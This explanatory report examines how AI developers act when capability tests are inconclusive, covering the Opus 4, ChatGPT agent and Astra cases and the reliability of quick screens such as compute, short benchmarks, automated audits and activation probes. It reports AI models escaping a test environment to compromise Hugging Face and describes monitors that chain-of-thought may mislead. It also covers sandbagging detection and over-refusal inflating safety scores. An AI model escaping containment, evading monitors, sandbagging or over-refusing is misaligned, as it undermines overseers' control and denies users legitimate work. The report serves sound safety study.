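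The main argument for a fixed default is that the company commits itself before it knows which model will be affected or how much a delay will cost. Surgeons and patients do something similar when they agree before an operation how to handle a borderline reading. A default also gives the company a reason to improve its tests if a vague result would require expensive safeguards that better evidence might show to be unnecessary. If the company could release the model after a vague result, it would have less reason to seek better evidence, which might only count against release.

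A default still requires some judgement. Anthropic's executives had to decide whether the case for safety was good enough, and they could have avoided the default by accepting a weak case. A rule that covers every unclear result can also be too cautious, because it restricts even grey-zone models that a developer could reasonably release during the evaluation and withdraw later if necessary. This problem grows as models improve, because fewer of them are plainly incapable of harm.

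Judgement works better than a fixed cut-off when the tests themselves are doubtful. A committee can consider, for example, whether a model scored highly because the questions had leaked into its training data. Judgement can also make a company more careful than the scores require, since OpenAI's group can ask for a deep dive on a model with low scores. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a committee has judged well if they do not know what the tests are. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, notes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities, beyond halting development until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

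OpenAI now monitors its models much more strictly by default during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation probes that run at every step as a model produces text. The probes pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

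This rule has what the release policies mostly lack: a quick screen, a slower check, a time limit and a cautious default. It is also easier to accept. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does, but a mistaken pause delays only one piece of internal work, which the teams can soon restart. The same rule would be much more expensive at release, because delaying a finished model could lose a company customers and revenue.

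## What happened when developers could not rule out a dangerous capability?

Anthropic first relied on its conservative default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for release under ordinary safeguards, but warned that a model in the near future might need stronger ones. Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the model wouldn't. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, the company released Opus 4 under its stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, and kept testing.

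The standard had two parts. Filters called Constitutional Classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would have needed a long time to copy them.

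Anthropic expected the filters to add moderately to its computing costs and to block some harmless requests. In 2026, it described the overall cost to the company as reasonable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, says staff had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that other companies offering the models ran the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something like the policy, but is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

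Anthropic had said it might relax the safeguards if further tests cleared the model. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could not show that the risk was low either, so the company kept the safeguards in place.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

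OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports mixed results from the quick tests. The model beat four-fifths of the experts with doctorates on multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, but it did worse than the median expert when it had to explain in its own words what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. It also scored above the human average on a virology test, but this was weak evidence of a new danger because GPT-4o, a much older model, had done so too.

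For a slower test, seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but it made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but the clearest evidence of danger was about more skilled people.

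OpenAI based its decision on the trend across its models. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several minor improvements can together push a model over it. Anthropic's old policy addressed the same problem by triggering a new full assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold since the last one.

Under the High rating, OpenAI also used two tiers of filters. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether the user could safely see it. OpenAI also trained the model never to give detailed help with high-risk work. This made the model less useful to legitimate biologists, because such work can also lead to vaccines and drugs, and OpenAI began building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. In a social media post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon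 development* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company gave its next main model the same rating, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that a later model specialised in biology did reach the High threshold in its tests. OpenAI was therefore right that its models were approaching the threshold, but a newer, more specialised model's result cannot show whether ChatGPT agent had already crossed it.

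### Astra

The third case, in cybersecurity, moved much faster. OpenAI's "Critical" level, the one above High, covers two abilities. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model's cyber capabilities were Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

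OpenAI applied the default inside the company, well before any release. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused any internal work that used the model but did not yet meet the new requirements. A model that can break into well-defended computers could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas one that might help a novice make a weapon is dangerous mainly once novices can use it.

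It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Under the rule described in the previous section, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, so a real problem could continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out another weakness. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and research has shown that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals.

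Once OpenAI decided to treat Astra as if it might be Critical, its framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

### The evidence that settled the question

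OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. Benchmarks alone could not have established this. OpenAI had already retired two tests for the High level because its models solved nearly everything in them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

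That score came partly from memory. In one task described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

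The slower tests were closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave Astra the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

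A successful attack is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, just as a slide showing invasion is strong evidence of cancer. If Astra had failed, OpenAI could not have been sure that it would also have failed with more time or better tools. But the first part of the threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the system card describes expert-led attacks on two, so OpenAI had to judge how far those results would carry over to other systems.

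An outside test gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a modern mobile device. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's browser attacks was carried out with the sandbox switched off. Effort may explain some of the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's, since OpenAI let Astra work on one browser for 41 hours with dozens of helpers. Irregular's results alone would probably have left Astra in the grey zone.

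### Release after a bad result

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical and 27 days after announcing that it might be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The slow test's Critical result determined which safeguards Astra needed but did not prevent its release.

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this to more people who defend computer systems. It also began monitoring customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When that happens, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if a customer's own software is calling the model directly.

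The company then had to decide whether these safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's own training, leaving the filters and monitors to catch it. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Assuming a model is dangerous when tests cannot rule it out does not resolve uncertainty about whether its safeguards are strong enough.

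### Separating the pauses

Astra's restrictions are separate from the pauses that followed an incident in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The table draws on OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

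| What OpenAI did | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored the work case by case |
| Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | Training resumed after two weeks |
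| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both, together with rapid progress in its research | The run restarted on 28 August |
| Paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Astra's test results | A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Astra's test results | OpenAI built a similar system for customers' use |

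Only the last two rows clearly show a conservative default. The two-week pause followed an accident, and a company that reacts strongly to an accident may not be as careful about an inconclusive test. Axios reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face.

The overlap also makes the burden of the default hard to measure. OpenAI wrote that higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much each of the two causes contributed. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company knows how long the release was delayed.

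### A grey zone that did not close

Astra spent less than four weeks in the grey zone. By then, Anthropic's models had been in one for more than a year because of uncertainty about biological weapons risk. In version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

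The two cases differ largely in what a developer can test. OpenAI could give Astra a real browser in a closed laboratory and see whether it broke in. No one can ethically ask a novice to make a biological weapon, so researchers must study harmless tasks and infer the rest. A trial with volunteers also takes much longer than 41 hours.

One of the policy's main purposes was to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic had hoped that the evidence would do this when a model crossed a threshold, but ambiguous results made this harder. Anthropic could justify its own precautions by saying that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but that was a poor argument for imposing them on everyone else. Anthropic also found governments more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules.

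The third reason was the difficulty of reaching the next level of security. The old policy implied that more capable models would need protection from the best-resourced state attackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that described this standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to meet the standard in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

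Karnofsky also argues that such a severe penalty would distort the testing. If crossing a threshold meant stopping for years, staff would face constant pressure to find that each model fell below it. A Risk Report, which describes the danger without triggering a fixed penalty, should be easier to write honestly. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of ambitious but achievable public goals on which it grades itself.

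### What critics said was lost

The biggest loss was Anthropic's commitment to stop. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Some critics had understood this promise as the main point of the policy. They said that employees had described it to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a promise a company can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment.

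Other critics were more concerned about the burden of proof. They said that if no company has to show that a model is safe enough for ordinary safeguards, releasing models without that proof becomes normal across the industry. They also doubted that reports would restrain companies, since a company can describe a risk frankly in a report and still decide to take it.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, read an early draft of the new policy. Painter told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

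Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the policy had still made it easy to believe Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He thought a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He denied that the new policy meant going ahead whatever the risk. If Anthropic proceeded with a high-risk model, it would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, including how its safeguards compared with competitors' and what it had done to warn the public.

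The decision theory in an earlier section helps explain the disagreement. If restricting a safe model causes a loss of 20 and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, a developer should restrict a model when the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If restriction instead means a pause of several years, with a loss of 500, the threshold rises to 33%. If rivals would cause nine-tenths of the harm anyway, the pause prevents a loss of only 100, and the threshold rises to 83%. With these numbers, a fixed rule to pause whenever danger is uncertain would be a mistake.

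But the numbers are invented, and a company choosing the real ones has a financial reason to overestimate the downsides of a pause and the harm its rivals would do anyway. Karnofsky is probably right that a severe penalty puts pressure on the people doing the tests. Removing the penalty eases that pressure but also removes the main consequence of an unclear result. A company writing a Risk Report still has an incentive to find the risk acceptable.

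Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text does little to ensure good reports, and that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap will drive safety work as strongly as the old commitments did. He hopes Anthropic's first reports will set a standard that other companies feel pressure to match.

### Do defaults survive commercial pressure?

The developers of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra kept to their default of treating an unclear result as dangerous when doing so required filters, security work and some delay. All three models still reached customers, and the remaining restrictions affected a small share of what people wanted to do with them.

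No developer has yet kept a default that required it to withhold a leading model for years. Anthropic had a rule that might have required this, but removed it before any model tested it. Its reasons may be good, but competition was among them. An observer in 2025 could not have predicted from the company's handling of Opus 4 that it would give up the rule nine months later.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether AI companies would slow themselves down or let their financial ambitions prevail. By 19 August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, and OpenAI had paused some work, but Axios observed that neither company was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

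A different problem arises when every new model falls in the grey zone. In the Cochrane review of ovarian masses, about 90 readings in 1,000 were borderline, few enough for surgeons to handle with a special rule. If every reading were borderline, surgeons would stop asking for frozen sections and choose one operation for everybody. Something similar has happened with the first biological threshold. Once a developer applies the stronger safeguards to all its leading models, repeating the old tests doesn't change which safeguards those models get.

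OpenAI has begun to shift its quick tests from the High capability level to the next level, Critical. Astra scored 48% on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, above the 36% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign of High capability, and OpenAI is considering retiring that test. It has introduced new biology tests for the Critical level, based on unpublished experimental data. In one, a model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the warning threshold of 0.60.

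These tests can distinguish between models again, at least for now. OpenAI admits that the warning levels are hard to set, and it chose several of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It is still working out which safeguards a model above the Critical biological threshold would need. If a model reaches a warning level before that work is done, a conservative default could require OpenAI to hold the model back, which would be a much greater burden than adding another filter.

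## How well do quick automated tests predict what a full evaluation finds?

Developers could set warning levels with more confidence if they knew how often a quick test and a full evaluation agree. Finding out would require giving both tests to many models and comparing the results, as Shen and colleagues compared two diagnoses for each of 903 tumours. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a dangerous capability. Researchers have instead compared quick and slow measures of narrower things. For example, they have compared short quizzes with long ones, and AI models' verdicts on conversations with people's verdicts on the same conversations.

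Some of these quick measures make most of their errors in the middle of the scale, as frozen sections of ovarian tumours do, while others fail at one end.

### Training compute

The easiest screen is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it requires no test. Developers know roughly what this number is, and more compute usually produces a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is therefore the best initial filter for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, since developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but also calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

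In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that sent only models above that threshold to full evaluation would have skipped these models.

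The rule might still have caught the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more compute. Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 are worth about three times the compute. If so, a developer could now use only 10²⁶ operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶. A fixed compute threshold therefore errs mainly by clearing models it should not, and this error grows as training methods improve.

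Reinforcement learning makes total training compute an even less reliable measure of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that OpenAI's o1 needed less than a tenth as much compute for its reasoning training as GPT-4o needed for its initial training. If such training adds a lot of ability for little compute, the total will understate what a model can do.

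*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold would grow by more each year. A moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. That would keep the evaluators' workload manageable, but it would still miss a small model trained by unusually good methods.

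Anthropic tried to correct for this with its old trigger, "effective compute", which took better methods into account. Another possibility is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A screen based on loss alone could therefore miss abilities that a model gains later. Nobody seems to have checked compute or loss against the results of full evaluations across a set of models.

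### Shorter benchmarks

Most questions in a benchmark reveal little about any particular model, because the model is almost certain to get them right or almost certain to get them wrong. Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, identifies the questions worth asking. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied it to language models, using two numbers for each question. One is its difficulty, *b*. The other is its discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. A model of ability *θ* gives the right answer with probability:

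*P* = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))]

A question provides *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) units of information about the model's ability. For a given *a*, this is largest when ability equals difficulty, where *P* is 50%. With *a* = 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25 units, and one that it has a 95% chance of passing provides 0.0475. About five of the easier questions therefore provide as much information as one of the harder ones. Doubling a question's discrimination, *a*, quadruples its information if *P* stays the same.

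An adaptive test uses this formula repeatedly. It starts by assuming the model has average ability, picks the most informative question, updates the estimate after the answer, and picks again. A strong model soon gets only hard questions. Before the test can run, researchers have to estimate *a* and *b* for every question from earlier models' answers.

Three studies from 2026 compared short tests with full ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They chose questions for the short tests using three-quarters of the models and checked the results on the rest. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, did much the same with six benchmarks, one of which, WMDP-Bio, covers biology relevant to weapons. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient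 Benchmarking in Production*, used 574 runs of a data-analysis agent, whose full test takes about three hours. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean the short test ranked the models in exactly the same order as the full one.

| Study | Full test | Adaptive short test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Three benchmarks of 296 to 1,318 questions | About 10 questions | Rank correlation 0.92 to 0.94 |
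| Spagliardi and colleagues | AIR-Bench 2024, 5,694 questions | 6 questions | Rank correlation 0.91 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | WMDP-Bio, 1,273 questions | 78 questions | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | SafetyBench, 11,435 questions | About 3,000 questions | Rank correlation 0.82 |
| She and Lin | 519 questions | 200 questions | Average error of 1.03 percentage points |

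Short tests do save work, but selecting their questions carefully often helps less than expected. On WMDP-Bio, 78 random questions reached a correlation of 0.86, and on SafetyBench random questions did much better than adaptive ones. For five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as careful selection once the test had 50 questions. The agent team of She and Lin chose a fixed set of questions covering the range of difficulty because it was simpler to run than an adaptive test.

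Like frozen sections, short tests are less reliable for cases in the middle, though for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a tester picks 200 of 519 questions at random. If the model would pass half of the full set, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if it would pass 95%. Borderline scores are easy to resolve by running the remaining questions. For example, a developer with an alert threshold of 60% can accept a short-test score of 40% but run the rest of the set if the score is 59%.

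At the top of the scale, however, a precise score can be nearly useless. If a model passes almost everything, *P* is close to 1 for every question and the information is close to zero, so the test cannot distinguish a model just able to pass from a far more capable one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this happening to the tests developers had relied on to show that their models fell below dangerous levels.

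New frontier models pose another problem, because researchers can only use existing models' answers to choose informative questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built short tests from the answers of weaker models and used them on the strongest 30% of models. A random sample of questions did better than all but one of the more elaborate methods. A developer testing its most capable model yet has the same problem, and should probably use random questions or the whole benchmark.

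All these studies judge a short test by a longer version of itself. This is like checking two frozen slices of a tumour against twenty frozen slices, with no permanent section. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that reproducing a benchmark's results with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

In their own results, models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its score on many safety benchmarks just by refusing more, and an average over all eight would hide this.

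Item response theory can also help detect some sandbagging. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones produces an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some questions. A check for unlikely patterns flagged at least 90% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but 35% of the runs in which it changed throughout. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught most of the runs that the check missed.

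The pattern check also flagged 10% of honest models, by design. If 20 models in 1,000 were sandbagging on selected questions, it would flag about 19 of them and 98 honest ones, so about one in six flagged models would actually be sandbagging. That rate is acceptable for deciding which models to examine further. The experiments do not show whether the checks would catch a model that developers had trained to evade them, or one that had learned on its own to recognise tests.

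### Biology questions and laboratory work

The best evidence on whether question sets predict practical danger comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory uplift study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the volunteers used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Nobody gave them instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

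The researchers had picked these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Leading models had outscored experts on some of these benchmarks. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had expected 27%, and skilled forecasters 12%.

This does not prove that the models were harmless, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, against 55% of those without it, and they got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The slow test was therefore inconclusive too, since that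 range includes everything from a slight hindrance to substantial help.

Still, the large benefit the forecasters expected did not appear, and the trial suggests why. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and know which answers are right. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when a model recommends the wrong material, as the models often did when volunteers had to assemble DNA. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

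This trial cannot show how well benchmark scores predict practical help across different models. Everyone in the AI group could switch between several models, so a model's score cannot be matched with its effect. The trial also had no weak model for comparison, so it could not test whether a low score is a reliable sign of safety. A study of ten models, with 75 volunteers for each model and another 75 without AI, would need 825 people. It would need many more if success were as rare as it was in this trial.

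A low score on a biology quiz is probably more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can hardly teach it. OpenAI takes the same view in its Frontier Governance Framework. But leading models no longer score low on such quizzes, so their developers get only the less informative result.

### Errors in opposite directions

Question sets can overstate how much a model would help someone in practice, but weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what a determined user could get it to do.

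This gap may have affected the laboratory trial too. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture, although they could have photographed their cells. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have closed the gap. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained novices, while their own study may understate what more skilled novices could achieve. They advise against treating the result as a worst case. The leading models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those the volunteers used.

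The two errors may not cancel out. A developer that sees a moderate score cannot tell whether the model is less useful than it looks, because laboratory work is harder than a quiz, or more useful, because the testers did not try hard enough. Extra effort in testing reduces only the second error. That extra effort may partly explain why OpenAI's experts got more out of Astra than Irregular did.

### Automated audits

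Other quick screens test how a model behaves. Anthropic has released two tools that use AI models to do work human auditors would otherwise do. Petri explores many kinds of conversation in search of worrying behaviour. Bloom measures how often a model shows one behaviour that a researcher specifies, such as sabotage or excessive flattery.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with four stages. One AI agent studies a description of the behaviour, and another invents situations that might bring it out. A third talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

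To check the judge, the team scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared the results with scores from 11 AI models acting as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With only 40 conversations, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.93. The figure may also overstate how well the Claude models judge, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by looking at those models' mistakes.

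Opus 4.1 and the human reviewers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores, a pattern that closely resembles the frozen section's. In a few cases, one gave a low score and the other a high one, either because the conversation was full of jargon or because the behaviour was open to interpretation.

Scores in the middle of the range were also unstable because the model's behaviour differed from one conversation to the next. When the team ran each situation five times, those with very low or very high average scores gave similar results every time, but those in between could score low on one run and high on another. A better judge would not remove this variation, so a developer would learn more from running these situations again than from asking a person to reread the transcript.

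The human scores reveal only the judge's interpretation errors. An audit can also make sampling errors, as a pathologist can. If the audit never creates a situation where the model misbehaves, both the judge and the human reviewer will correctly find nothing wrong.

Gupta and colleagues found that sampling errors can be large. They gave models hidden instructions to show various quirks, then varied which AI model talked to them. For a quirk called "increasing pep", Opus 4.1 produced a gap of about six points on the ten-point scale between the altered model and the normal one. Given the same situations, GPT-5 produced a gap of about one point. A developer using GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk was barely there.

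With Opus 4.1 in the role, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. These results are encouraging, but a model instructed to misbehave probably does so more obviously than one that picked up a bad habit during training.

Bloom has also reproduced one earlier evaluation, designed separately by Anthropic's researchers, of whether models favour themselves when judging between options. It ranked four Claude models in the same order as the original. The team had given Bloom examples that imitated the original, so the match is more likely than the 1 in 24 chance that two unrelated tests would agree on the order. The absolute rates differed, so a cut-off chosen for one test would not carry over to the other.

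No published work appears to compare Petri with human auditors investigating the same models. Such a comparison would be especially useful because developers rely on Petri to find problems nobody has thought to specify.

### Activation probes with a second opinion

A system that screens single conversations is the closest match to the frozen section's two tiers. When a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany dangerous requests. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

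*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes how to combine a probe with a larger model. The probe scores every conversation. The system sends the conversations nearest the median score to the larger model and averages the two scores. The other conversations keep the probe's score. With 1,000 conversations and room to send 10%, the larger model would read those ranked 451st to 550th.

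The researchers also tried sending the larger model the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, and tried letting it overrule the probe. Sending the middle group and averaging gave the most consistent results. This is some evidence that a probe, like a frozen section, benefits most from a second opinion in the middle of its range.

But the middle of the ranking is a sensible grey zone only if about half the conversations are the kind the probe is meant to detect. In ordinary use, perhaps 10 in 1,000 are dangerous. A reasonably good probe would rank most of those near the top, far from the middle, so the larger model would review conversations that are plainly harmless. A developer should instead centre the grey zone on the score at which it would act, as it would when setting cut-offs for whole models.

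The fewer conversations need a second look, the more the developer saves. Suppose the larger model costs 1,000 times as much to run as the probe. Sending it 10% of conversations costs about a tenth as much as sending it all of them. To keep the whole system within twice the cost of the probe alone, the developer could send the larger model at most one conversation in 1,000.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a 2025 system by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues came close to this ideal, achieving most of the larger model's performance at detecting misuse without using significantly more computation than the probe. Researchers used the same idea in 2001 to find objects in images. A first stage that needed little computation quickly discarded most of the image, and they used more computing power only on the parts that remained.

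The larger model isn't always better than the probe. According to the same paper, Youstra and colleagues found in 2025 that probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests disguised in a cipher. Letting the larger model overrule the probe on such a request could make the result worse. Agreement with the larger model is also a poor measure of the probe's accuracy when the larger model is wrong.

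These systems also assess individual conversations, while a release decision covers the whole model. A probe can flag a conversation that looks dangerous, and the developer can block it within seconds. To screen a whole model this way, the developer would have to choose a set of conversations and count how many the system flagged. The count would depend on which conversations the developer chose and whether they drew out the model's full capabilities.

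## How would anyone learn what the quick test misses?

Hospitals find the frozen section's mistakes because they check its clear answers as well as its doubtful ones. After the operation, a technician thaws the remaining frozen tissue, embeds it in wax and cuts a permanent section from it. The College of American Pathologists' *Practical Guide to Specimen Handling in Surgical Pathology* (Lott, Tunnicliffe and colleagues, 2025) includes this step. The laboratory also makes permanent sections from the rest of the specimen. A pathologist then compares the final diagnosis with the answer the surgeon received during the operation.

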